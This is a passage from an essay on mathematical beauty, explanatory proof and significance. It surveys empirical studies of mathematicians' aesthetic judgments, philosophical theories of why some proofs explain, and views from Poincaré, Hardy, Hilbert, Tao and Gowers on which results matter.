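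Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why ease of processing affects belief so broadly. People deciding whether a claim is true consider whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether its source is credible. They can check each point carefully or rely on how easy the claim is to process, and ease counts in its favour on every point. If he is right, the same feeling of ease can make an idea seem both beautiful and true. That would be a problem for anyone who treats beauty as a guide to truth, as the physicist Paul Dirac did when he advised researchers to strive mainly for mathematical beauty.

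Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, looked for this effect in arithmetic. In two experiments, they showed people two dot patterns to add and a third as the total. Some of the totals were wrong, and people had to decide quickly whether each addition was correct. They said yes more often when the patterns were symmetric.

In the experiments, symmetry made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect additions, so they were apparently using it as a sign of correctness. If symmetry had simply made the dots easier to count, people should have accepted more of the correct additions and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose that with irregular patterns someone accepts 70 of 100 correct additions and 40 of 100 wrong ones. With symmetric patterns, better counting might change those numbers to 80 and 30, while a greater tendency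 to say "yes" might change them to 80 and 50.

So a pleasing feature can make false mathematics look right, at least to people who have to guess. But the experimenters asked about correctness, not beauty. A mathematician who admires a proof has usually had time to check it, and may go on admiring it for years.

### What mathematicians call beautiful

In 1988 David Wells, a writer on mathematics, asked readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. He counted 68 of the 76 completed questionnaires he received. *Jsou to ty nejkrásnější* (Wells, 1991), the Czech translation of his 1990 article, gives the full results. Euler's identity, e^(iπ) = −1, had the highest average score, 7.7. Euler's formula for polyhedra (the corners plus the faces equal the edges plus two) and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes both scored 7.5. The irrationality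 of √2 scored 6.7, and the four-colour theorem scored 6.2 despite its computer-assisted proof.

Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. One of the two theorems with the lowest average, 3.9, was an identity of Srinivasa Ramanujan's about the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. There are 5 ways for 4 (4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), 30 for 9 and 135 for 14. The identity makes it obvious that the count for every fifth number from 4 onwards is a multiple of 5. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood had called it supremely beautiful, and one respondent, R. P. Lewis, gave it 12 out of 10. Another theorem, that at any party two people know the same number of guests, averaged only 4.7, but more than a quarter of respondents gave it 7 or higher.

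Their reasons also conflicted. David Singmaster marked down a theorem because it had no simple proof, and Wells commented that he would have marked it up for the same reason, as a sign of depth. Others took points off theorems that were too easy. Tony Gardiner objected that theorems are not usually beautiful and that ideas and proofs are what attract mathematicians. His objection gives some support to Breitenbach. Alan Laverty considered giving one theorem a 10, then decided it didn't excite him that much and gave it a 2.

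Wells concluded that it is at least a gross simplification to think that mathematicians mostly agree about beauty. The readers who replied were volunteers, so their average scores may not represent the profession, but his conclusion depends only on how much the scores varied. If anything, he understated the disagreement, because he left out eight questionnaires, including one from a reader who gave every theorem 0 and explained that mathematics is a tool and beauty is in art.

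Survey scores cannot show what people mean by "beautiful". In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked more than 200 mathematicians to think of a proof and say how well each of 80 adjectives described it. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found four groups of adjectives. "Beautiful" and "elegant" were grouped with words like "ingenious", "striking" and "deep", which Inglis and Aberdein called aesthetics. The other groups were intricacy ("dense", "difficult"), utility ("practical", "efficient") and precision ("careful", "rigorous").

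"Simple" was roughly the opposite of "intricate" and had no strong relation to "beautiful" or "elegant". This counts against the old idea that mathematical beauty is simplicity, and it fits poorly with a fluency theory that expects simple things to please most. "Deep" and "beautiful" went together, although philosophers treat them differently. Perhaps depth is part of what makes proofs beautiful. But people who like a proof may also apply every favorable word on the list to it, as the undergraduates in the 2024 experiment on sums of odd numbers may have done.

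Everyone in that survey had a different proof in mind, so it could not measure agreement. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians the same proof. They took it from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, two mathematicians' attempt at a real version of Erdős's imaginary volume. It proves Sylvester's theorem, which says that for any finite set of points that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

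The proof pairs each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line. There are finitely many such pairs, so in one of them the distance from the point P to the line is the smallest. Suppose this line contained three of the points. At least two of them would be on the same side of the spot where the perpendicular from P meets the line (or one of them exactly on it). A new line through P and the farther of those two from that spot would be closer to the nearer one than the old line is to P, which contradicts the choice of the smallest distance. So the old line contains exactly two of the points.

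Of the 112 mathematicians, 60.4% scored this proof below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and 31.5% scored it above. They also disagreed widely about how intricate, precise and useful it was. This counts against the idea that experts recognise a "Book proof" when they see one, although the result comes from only one proof.

In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic*, Inglis and Aberdein repeated the exercise with 203 mathematicians and told half of them where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof more highly than those who did not. Applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with Erdős's Book, did not show this effect. Reputation therefore affects at least some judgments of beauty. Someone who hears that experts admire a proof may look harder and find what they saw in it, so the effect need not be mere conformity.

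### Agreement, and where it might come from

Mathematicians agree much more when they compare things in pairs. In a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about the criteria for beauty. In one experiment, 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each chose the more beautiful equation in each of 20 pairs. When each group was randomly split in half, the scores of the two halves correlated on average at between .70 and .72. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at .846 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at .781 with the undergraduates'.

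The same method worked for proofs. Thirty-one British mathematicians compared eight proofs and ranked Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes first. The split-half correlation averaged .643, well below the .947 for explanatory value in the cubic-equation experiment. But the judges in that experiment made three times as many comparisons and looked at different proofs, so the gap doesn't show that beauty is more disputed than explanatory value.

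These results support Mejía Ramos and colleagues' suspicion that the 112 mathematicians disagreed partly because each graded a single proof without comparing it to another. Two mathematicians can both prefer Euclid's proof to Sylvester's even if one calls Euclid's "beautiful" and Sylvester's "quite nice" while the other calls them "quite nice" and "dull". But agreement about rankings does not show that the beauty is in the equations, because mathematicians in Britain and China learn much of the same mathematics, and several of the equations, including Euler's identity, are famous for being beautiful. The experiment did not measure how familiar each person was with each equation.

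Length mattered too. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters in an equation predicted a score lower by nearly a quarter of the whole range. This is consistent with the earlier finding that beauty is not simplicity, because a short equation can be hard to understand.

If shared training fully explained why people agree about mathematical beauty, people without that training should not agree. Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, therefore asked laypeople to rate how similar simple mathematical arguments, written with little notation, were to various landscape paintings. A second study used classical piano music instead of paintings. People's answers were consistent with one another. In a third study, people rated the arguments and artworks for beauty and other qualities. Their judgments of beauty depended mainly on elegance, profundity and clarity,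 for both mathematics and art, and these ratings could predict which arguments and artworks people in the earlier study had found similar.

According to a Yale press release that Therapy Toronto reposted as *Study looks at how people gauge the beauty of math*, 300 people rating nine such qualities agreed more than chance would predict. Inglis, whose own work had led him to expect the opposite, told Scientific American that the results were counterintuitive but very persuasive. They show that people who aren't mathematicians can respond to a proof somewhat as they respond to a picture. But agreement better than chance can still be weak, and the study used only four proofs, according to Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art*. Johnson and Steinerberger also saw signs that expertise sharpens intuitions, so training probably matters even if taste does not begin with it.

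### Fifteen mathematicians in a scanner

In *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (2014), Zeki, Romaya and colleagues asked whether mathematical beauty affects the brain as other kinds of beauty do. Mathematicians at postgraduate or postdoctoral level in London rated 60 equations from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful). Two or three weeks later, they saw each equation again for 16 seconds in a brain scanner and called it ugly, neutral or beautiful. A few days later, they rated how well they understood each one, from 0 to 3. The researchers analysed the data from 15 people.

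The more beautiful a person found an equation, the more activity there was in a part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Earlier experiments had linked the same part to beauty in music and pictures. Ratings of understanding and beauty were correlated (.413), but they differed often enough for the researchers to separate the two statistically. Of the 333 ratings where someone claimed profound understanding, 205 were "beautiful", 97 "neutral" and 31 "ugly". The link between beauty and brain activity remained after the researchers controlled for understanding.

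This is some evidence against the view that mathematicians use "beautiful" only as a metaphor, although Rieger calls it suggestive rather than conclusive. The sample was small, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = .047, against a cutoff of .05). The region also responds to other pleasant things, such as a favourite drink, and Zeki and colleagues acknowledge that beauty is hard to separate from pleasure and reward. Rota could say that enlightenment is pleasant too, and a four-point scale for understanding may not distinguish following an equation from being enlightened by it.

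The scans could not show whether beauty is objective. The brain is active when someone sees that one stone is bigger than another, which is an objective difference, but it would also be active if beauty were entirely in the mathematician's response. Zeki and colleagues suggest that beauty has an abstract neurological quality that is independent of culture and learning. The shared brain region may support this as a claim about the feeling of beauty, but culture and learning could still influence which equations produce that feeling. Their follow-up paper, *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, calls mathematical beauty the most extreme example of an aesthetic experience that depends on culture and learning.

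The mathematicians sometimes rated the same equation differently the second time. Their two sets of beauty ratings correlated at .612, and on three occasions someone gave an equation the top score at home but called it ugly in the scanner. If beauty is a fixed property of an equation, people perceive it rather unreliably.

### Beauty that takes years to see

The fluency theory has an obvious problem with difficult mathematics. If beauty were ease of processing, we would expect mathematicians to find 2 + 2 = 4 beautiful. Nobody processes Ramanujan's identity easily on first sight, yet Lewis scored it highly and listed its difficult proof among his reasons. Another respondent marked down the party theorem for being too easy.

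A defender of the theory can reply that fluency depends on the person as well as the object. After years of study, an expert sees at a glance what a beginner has to work out line by line. In *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations*, Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues (2021) had 20 mathematics students and 20 other students sort 64 equations into nine piles from least to most aesthetic. Both groups placed familiar equations higher, and the effect was larger for the mathematics students. This fits the reply, although people also understand familiar equations better, and textbooks may favour beautiful ones.

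Familiarity alone cannot explain beauty, because mathematicians know 2 + 2 = 4 better than anything in number theory and don't find it more beautiful. The theory also has to take account of expectation. People don't notice ease when they expect it, but sudden ease after a long struggle can be delightful. Wells quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah's remark that elegance is more or less synonymous with simplicity, to which Roger Penrose responded that the simplicity has to be unexpected. The role of expectation would also explain why beauty can fade. The French writer François Le Lionnais thought that Euler's identity, once so astonishing, had come to seem entirely natural, and a remarkable number of Wells's respondents gave low marks to the theorems at the top of his list. One respondent, Gerhard Domanski, tried to correct for this by scoring each theorem by how he had felt when he first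 heard it.

With these additions the theory can explain beauty that comes only after hard study, but it no longer shows that the beauty is a mistake. Years of work would make the original four-colour proof familiar, but they would not reduce its 1,936 cases to one idea. Apostol's proof becomes easy because it rests on a single construction, and that is a fact about the proof. A trained reader may notice this fact through a sudden sense of ease. Beauty would then be a response, as Breitenbach thinks, but to the kind of property Hardy listed.

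The feeling misleads people when the ease comes from somewhere else, as it did with the symmetric dots. Clear printing or a resemblance to familiar arguments can make an argument easier to follow without making it better. Experts have more trouble noticing the effect of familiarity in themselves, particularly if McAllister is right, in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, that mathematicians learn to find beauty in the kinds of work that have succeeded.

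## Why do some proofs explain while others only establish?

Barker complained that the proof of the second recursion theorem doesn't show why the theorem is true, and complaints of this kind are very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", and thought that scientific knowledge required the second kind. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained that we have to agree with proofs by contradiction even though they don't show why the conclusion is true.

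A proof can't explain a theorem by giving its cause, as scientific explanations often do, because mathematical facts don't happen at particular times or cause one another. Pointing to the axioms isn't enough either, because an explanatory proof and an unexplanatory one may start from the same axioms. The difference must lie in how each proof gets from the axioms to the theorem.

### Sixteen numbers on a keypad

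Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses an example from a calculator keypad, whose rows from top to bottom are 789, 456 and 123. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in order, and then in reverse, produces a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, the left-hand column gives 741147 and one of the diagonals gives 951159. Each of the eight lines can be typed in either direction, which makes sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

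Sixteen divisions are enough to prove this. For example, 123321 is 37 × 3333 and 741147 is 37 × 20031. Anyone who does all sixteen can be certain of the theorem, but will probably find it more puzzling than before.

A better proof starts from the fact that the digits on each line go up or down in equal steps. The steps are 1 along a row, 3 along a column, and 2 or 4 along a diagonal. So the digits are a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is negative if they go down, and the six-digit number is

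100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

This adds up to 111111a + 12210d, which equals 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 is 33 × 37, the number is divisible by 37 whatever a and d are. For 741147, a is 7 and d is −3, so the number is 1221 × 607.

The algebra also shows that the keypad matters only because its lines have equal steps. The digits 1, 3 and 5 don't lie on a line, but they go up in equal steps, so 135531 must be a multiple of 37 too. The sixteen divisions don't show this. Lange takes the algebraic proof from a journal article titled "No Coincidence".

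### What does the better proof have?

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes something mentioned in the theorem from other members of its family. Readers should be able to see that the result depends on this property because the theorem changes or fails when they substitute another member of the family.

One of his examples is another proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Any square number contains each of its prime factors an even number of times, so a² and b² each contain an even number of 2s. But 2b² contains one more 2 than b², so it contains an odd number of 2s and can't equal a². If we replace 2 with 3, we can count 3s instead and prove that √3 is irrational. If we replace 2 with 4, the argument fails, as it should, because √4 is 2.

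In 1987 Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that a proof can explain without meeting this test. Their example was the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem. According to this theorem, a continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no gaps or jumps) that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other equals zero somewhere in between. They thought this proof was explanatory if any proof was, but changing the kind of number doesn't turn it into a proof of something else. If only fractions are allowed, for example, x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but never zero, so the proof fails.

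Lange argues that a proof can also meet Steiner's test without explaining. The product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. The same result can be proved by induction, by checking 1 × 2 × 3 and then showing that if one product is divisible by 6, so is the next. Lange thinks the induction does not explain the result, because it treats the first product as a special case. He argues that it still meets Steiner's test, because it can be adapted to show that the product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 24. This counterexample is less convincing than Resnik and Kushner's, since Lange concedes that the induction falls short of explaining the result only "by a whisker".

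Philip Kitcher proposed in 1981 that explanation is unification, in mathematics as in science. Darwin's theory, for instance, accounts for both fossils and Galápagos finches with the same kind of argument. Kitcher imagines the best collection of argument patterns, one that covers the most facts with the fewest patterns and strictly limits what counts as an instance of each. An argument explains if it follows one of the patterns in that collection.

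But brute-force methods can also be very unifying. Coordinates turn a huge range of geometrical problems into algebra, so the method of using them should easily qualify for Kitcher's collection. We can prove that the diagonals of a trapezoid with equal slanting sides are equal by giving each corner coordinates and applying Pythagoras's theorem to each diagonal, which produces the same expression twice. But the diagonals seem to be equal because the trapezoid is its own mirror image and reflection swaps them. Lange, who makes this objection with another theorem about trapezoids, adds that we can often tell whether a proof explains just by reading it, without considering what else its method could prove.

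In his own theory, a proof explains a result with a striking feature if it derives the result from a similar feature of the original problem. The keypad numbers are striking because every one of them is divisible by 37, and the algebra derives this from something else they all share. The sixteen divisions treat each number separately, so they don't explain the result.

Other results are striking because of their symmetry. In an example Lange takes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz, a machine picks a random number p between 0 and 1 and makes a coin whose probability of landing heads is p. Someone flips the coin 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, with a probability of 1/2001. A calculus proof exists, but it reaches the answer only after a long series of cancellations, and Zeitz said it sheds "no real light" on why the result is true.

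In a better proof, the same machine picks 2,000 more numbers, one for each flip, and a flip counts as heads if its number is less than p, which happens with probability p. The number of heads is then the number of later picks that are smaller than the first. Since the machine picks all 2,001 numbers in the same way, the first is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, or in any other position. This symmetry among the picks is why every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely.

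If Lange is right, some mathematical facts have no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, with 1828 twice in a row. We can calculate these digits from a formula for e, but no familiar formula contains anything like this repetition, and mathematicians regard it as a coincidence. Lange also claims that it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of a result with nothing striking about it, such as the fact that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4.

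Mejía Ramos and colleagues suggest that their cubic-equation experiment may count against this last claim. The equation was x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, which holds only when x is 1 or 4. This result isn't obviously more striking than Lange's integral, yet the judges agreed closely about which arguments best explained it. Lange could reply that they were judging clarity instead, or that something about the equation stood out to them, such as the fact that it has only two solutions. But if almost any result has some feature that could stand out, his theory rules out very little.

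All three theories are mainly about proofs. D'Alessandro (2020), in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, uses "proof chauvinism" for the assumption that all or most mathematical explanations essentially involve explanatory proofs. He points out that mathematicians often talk about what a conjecture would explain if it were true, before they know whether it is. Lange agrees that not every explanation is a proof. One of his examples is Joseph-Louis Lagrange's work of 1770–71 on equations involving x³ or x⁴. Earlier mathematicians had found various tricks for solving them, and Lagrange explained why the tricks worked by showing that they were all fundamentally the same method.

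### Explanation for whom?

Different features of a theorem may stand out to different observers. Lange accepts that if extraterrestrials noticed different features from us, they ought to count different proofs as explanatory. But he denies that explanation is purely subjective, because the fact that a feature stands out doesn't settle whether a proof uses a similar feature in the problem.

Resnik and Kushner, as Weber and Verhoeven report, held that there is no objective distinction between explanatory and non-explanatory proofs, because every proof answers at least one why-question: why the theorem is true. In their view, people call a proof explanatory when it is the kind they want, perhaps because it is clear or supplies extra information. Lange objects that people can want a proof for other reasons. Someone might want to see all sixteen divisions and still wonder afterwards why they all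 leave no remainder.

A less sceptical view also makes explanation depend on its audience. *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* (2023) points out that an explanation might have to satisfy a class, a particular student, a colleague, mathematicians in general or oneself. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos build a theory on this idea, in which an explanation is whatever produces understanding in its audience, provided it does so in the normal way and not by magic.

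They take understanding to be well-organised knowledge in long-term memory. Organisation matters because people can consciously think about only a few things at once. The phone number 01123 581321 is hard to keep in mind unless you notice that it is the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21). A good proof similarly helps readers pick out what matters and connect it to what they know. Characterizing properties, unification and striking features would all help with this, so Steiner, Kitcher and Lange may each have mistaken a common feature of explanations for a definition.

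A story about Steiner supports this. The logician Solomon Feferman challenged him to find the characterizing property in a proof that seemed explanatory, and Steiner eventually found one. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos point out that Feferman can't have relied on that property when he judged the proof explanatory, since he hadn't noticed it.

One worry about the functional theory is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. But we can test whether they understand it. Someone who understands the keypad proof should be able to tell, without dividing, that 135531 is a multiple of 37. They should also see that the proof doesn't cover 124421, which is not a multiple of 37. A proof can therefore explain more to one reader than to another, but a reader's liking it isn't enough to make it explanatory.

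It is harder to say whether a proof could explain a theorem if nobody could understand the proof. Steiner's theory allows this, because it concerns only the mathematics. The functional theory does not, which seems closer to what people want when they ask for an explanation. But part of what produces understanding in the keypad proof is a fact about the digits that was true before anyone noticed it.

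### Do mathematicians care about explanation?

Steiner wrote that mathematicians routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that merely demonstrate. Resnik and Kushner replied that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining". In *Using corpus linguistics to investigate mathematical explanation* (2019), Mejía-Ramos, Alcock and colleagues tested these claims by counting how often "explain" and 17 related words appeared in the 5,087 mathematics papers and 11,787 physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the first four months of 2009.

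Mathematicians do write about explaining, but less than physicists do and less than people do in general. Words related to explaining occurred 159 times per million words in mathematics papers and 363 times per million in physics papers, compared with about 250 to 260 in two large collections of general English. At least one of these words appeared in 37% of the mathematics papers and 55% of the physics papers. Mathematicians used "prove" and related words nearly 23 times as often.

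The researchers also compared "explain why" with "explain how", including variants such as "explanation why".

| | "Explain why" | "Explain how" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 247 | 458 |
| Physics papers | 952 | 353 |

Papers from the next four months showed the same pattern. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues conclude that philosophers who want to understand how mathematicians write about explanation may be wrong to focus on explaining why. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn techniques they can use elsewhere, which may be why "how" is so common.

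A count like this can miss many explanations, because a proof can explain a theorem without using the word. The researchers tried eight other expressions, including "the reason why", but these added only about 10% to the total. Mathematicians may also save their explanations for conversation. *Explanation in mathematical conversations*, a study of online mathematics forums, found that explanation is widespread there and not limited to proofs.

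The cubic-equation experiment gives better evidence that the distinction means something to mathematicians, because they were asked about it directly. Sixteen of the judges worked at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. The two groups' scores for the nine arguments correlated at .909, so the agreement was not confined to one university. The scores from pure and applied mathematicians correlated at .957.

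Their rankings don't fit the traditional view of proofs by contradiction. The one in the experiment first checks that 1 and 4 are solutions and then shows that a third solution would imply that 1 = 0. It came fourth of the nine, well above the picture, although Arnauld and Nicole would have expected it to do badly. A computer calculation came last; it found solutions extremely close to 1 and 4 but didn't show that they were exact. Again, one example of each type is a small sample.

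The close agreement is a problem for the view that "explanatory" just means whatever a particular reader wants. It is less of a problem for the functional theory, because professional mathematicians all know a lot about equations like this one and may have imagined similar students reading the arguments. On this theory, the lower agreement that Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect for specialised proofs would come from greater differences in what readers know.

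### Knowing that four colours are enough

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Like Apostol in his proof about √2, they supposed that there was a counterexample and considered the smallest one. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to appear in that map. The computer then checked that any map containing one of these arrangements could be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps could. None of the arrangements could therefore appear in a smallest counterexample, so there are no counterexamples.

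This strategy is easy to understand, but the proof gives no common reason why all 1,936 arrangements pass the check. It resembles the sixteen divisions in this respect. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in 2005 and verified it with a proof checker called Coq. This gave mathematicians even better grounds for believing the theorem but did not explain why four colours are enough.

A theorem whose known proofs don't explain it may have a simpler reason that nobody has found, or it may have none. Lange suggests that Morley's theorem may have no explanation. If each angle of any triangle is divided into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. Lange knows of no proof that derives this symmetry from a symmetry in the problem.

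The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought people wanted to understand a proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want a list. This is his interpretation, and some critics did worry that no person could check the computer's work. But if doubt had been the only problem, mathematicians would have had nothing left to look for after Gonthier's formal proof.

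Thurston thought the real measure of mathematicians' success is whether they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He listed several ways to understand the derivative, including as the slope of a tangent, the speed at an instant, and what one sees when looking at a graph under stronger and stronger microscopes. The differences between these ways of thinking tend to disappear when someone writes them out as formal definitions. So two people might accept the same definitions and proofs and still understand the subject differently.

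Thurston saw in his own career what can happen when results spread faster than understanding. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations (a topic in geometry), and within a couple of years other mathematicians began to leave the field, though he thought it still had good questions. He blamed his papers, which were hard to read without background knowledge he had not explained, and a system that rewards people for proving theorems, since others saw little left to get credit for. It is hard to know how much each cause mattered, but his theorems alone were not enough to keep the subject going.

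He tried to do better with his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, by sending informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He also found that how well a proof works depends on its audience. Topologists could grasp parts of one proof in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin following them. With other parts it was the other way round.

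*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he never fully published his proof of a major result about these spaces and had called it a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints". In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful not to assume that others need only what he needs. Thurston's own readers gave them some support, telling him that his notes were inspiring but that their seminars had spent three weeks on the details of a single section and that more explanation would help.

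## How do mathematicians decide which problems and results matter?

Thurston thought there were still good questions about foliations when other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He and the people who left judged its significance differently. All mathematicians make judgments like this because nobody has time to work on everything, and some have tried to explain how they do it.

### What makes a result or a problem worth having

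Poincaré (1908), in *The future of Mathematics*, began with the problem that there are too many mathematical facts to remember. A mathematician can combine known elements in millions of ways, and Poincaré thought that an isolated combination was worthless. He measured a result's importance by how much thought it saves. Once somebody had counted pebbles to work out that 6 × 7 = 42 and written it down, nobody else had to count them again. A long calculation can save a great deal of thought if it shows how to answer a whole class of questions, but it saves none if it answers only one. He therefore valued new results that united facts people already knew but had thought unrelated.

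Hardy used a similar test in *A Mathematician's Apology*. He called a theorem "serious" if it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant if it has natural links to many others. For contrast, he mentioned that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals: 8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089. (This leaves aside palindromes and numbers that end in 0.) Hardy thought this was fine for a puzzle column but not serious, partly because neither the fact nor its proof generalises to anything interesting.

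Poincaré measured a result's importance by what it yields, whereas Hardy thought a theorem's consequences were only evidence of its seriousness. By analogy, Hardy wrote that Shakespeare influenced the English language far more than the playwright Thomas Otway did, but was the better poet because he wrote better poetry. On Hardy's view, a theorem could be serious even if nobody ever used it.

Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, was more concerned with what to work on next. He told a congress in Paris that a good problem is easy to understand, difficult enough to be tempting but not hopeless, and a guide to hidden truths. One of his examples was Johann Bernoulli's challenge to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to another in the shortest time. The calculus of variations, which finds the best curve or surface for some purpose, grew out of this problem. But Hilbert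 warned that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because that depends on what mathematics gains from it.

Tao gives the longest list of criteria in *What is good mathematics?*, where he names 21 ways for mathematics to be good and leaves room for more. They include solving a major problem, inventing a technique, finding a unifying idea, writing a clear survey and teaching well. Rigour, which a proof checker can certify, is only one of the 21. Tao also gives an example of valuable work that wasn't fully correct. He and Green proved their theorem on progressions in the primes using a construction from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error.

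These criteria can conflict. A theorem that unites several fields may take years of study to understand, so it can do well on Poincaré's test and badly on Hilbert's demand for clarity. Hardy wanted theorems to be general but thought that too much generality made them insipid. Tao describes how a field can decline by pursuing one or two merits at the expense of the rest. It might restate old results in more and more technical frameworks without discovering anything new, or solve unrelated problems by methods that each work only once. In a 1947 essay that Woit quotes in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, John von Neumann worried about subjects that drift far from their origins in experience until only aesthetics guides them. He thought they could split into "a multitude of insignificant branches" unless neighbouring subjects or people with very good taste kept them in check.

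Tao sees no agreed way to rank his 21 qualities, but he told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2024) that mathematicians' different ideals of good mathematics tend to converge on the same thing. In his essay he suggests that this is because mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others. His example is Szemerédi's theorem and the many ideas that grew out of it. But Tao chose this success in hindsight. A proper test of his conjecture would also include work that looked equally good at the time and led nowhere.

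### Problem solvers and theory builders

Mathematicians disagree about what matters partly because their aims differ. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers invites them to compare two statements: that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both, but many agree more strongly with one.

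Atiyah was a theory builder. He said in 1984 that he had practically never started with a particular goal, except to understand mathematics. Hilbert, by contrast, thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. Erdős was a problem solver who left an enormous number of problems and solutions but much less theory.

Atiyah argued, as Poincaré had, that mathematicians produce more than anyone can remember, so the results that last are those that fit into an organised theory. By this standard, combinatorics can look like a collection of clever puzzles. Gowers, who worked in combinatorics, replied that it is organised too, but by general principles that people learn from proofs and seldom state as theorems.

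One of his examples is a proof by Erdős about groups of acquaintances. Any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Erdős's argument shows that 100 people need not include ten of either kind. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of people, with heads meaning that they know each other. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100. Each group of ten contains 45 pairs, so the chance that all its tosses match is 2/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. On average, the tosses produce about 0.98 groups of ten who all know each other or are all strangers. Since the average is below 1, some sequence of tosses must produce no such group.

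Gowers points out that this result is famous because people learned from it to look for an object by choosing one at random, and not because it was difficult, had applications or settled an old question. The method made many other problems easy. A theory builder who looks only at the statement will see a fact about parties, while a problem solver will rank the result highly because of the method in its proof.

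The two cultures can disagree about depth for the same reason. A theory builder may call a theorem deep because its proof uses another major theorem, which itself depends on a third. Proofs in combinatorics are often self-contained, so the subject can seem shallow. But Gowers argues that a combinatorialist may need principles from earlier proofs to have any hope of finding a new one, even if the new proof cites none of them.

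Gowers also explains how a problem that looks like a puzzle can matter. Any group of 4ᵏ people must include k who all know each other or k who are all strangers. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number, and felt almost embarrassed to admit it because many mathematicians would not take the question seriously. He valued the problem because an improvement seemed to require a new way of handling the whole network at once. In the known argument, one looks closely at a few people and discards most of the rest. Four mathematicians brought the number below 4 in 2023. Gowers cared less about the number than about the technique he expected an improvement to require, so his judgment that the problem mattered was partly a prediction.

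### Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1816 the Paris Academy of Sciences offered a prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The prize did not tempt Gauss, who wrote to the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers that the theorem had very little interest for him as an isolated proposition, because he could easily write down many such statements that nobody could prove or disprove. The discussion thread *Fermat's Last Theorem* dates the letter to 21 March that year.

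People often stop quoting the letter there, but Today in Science History's *Fermat Theorem Quotes* includes the next part, where Gauss says he had returned to some old ideas for a great extension of number theory because of the problem. If those ideas worked out, he expected Fermat's theorem to be one of the least interesting corollaries.

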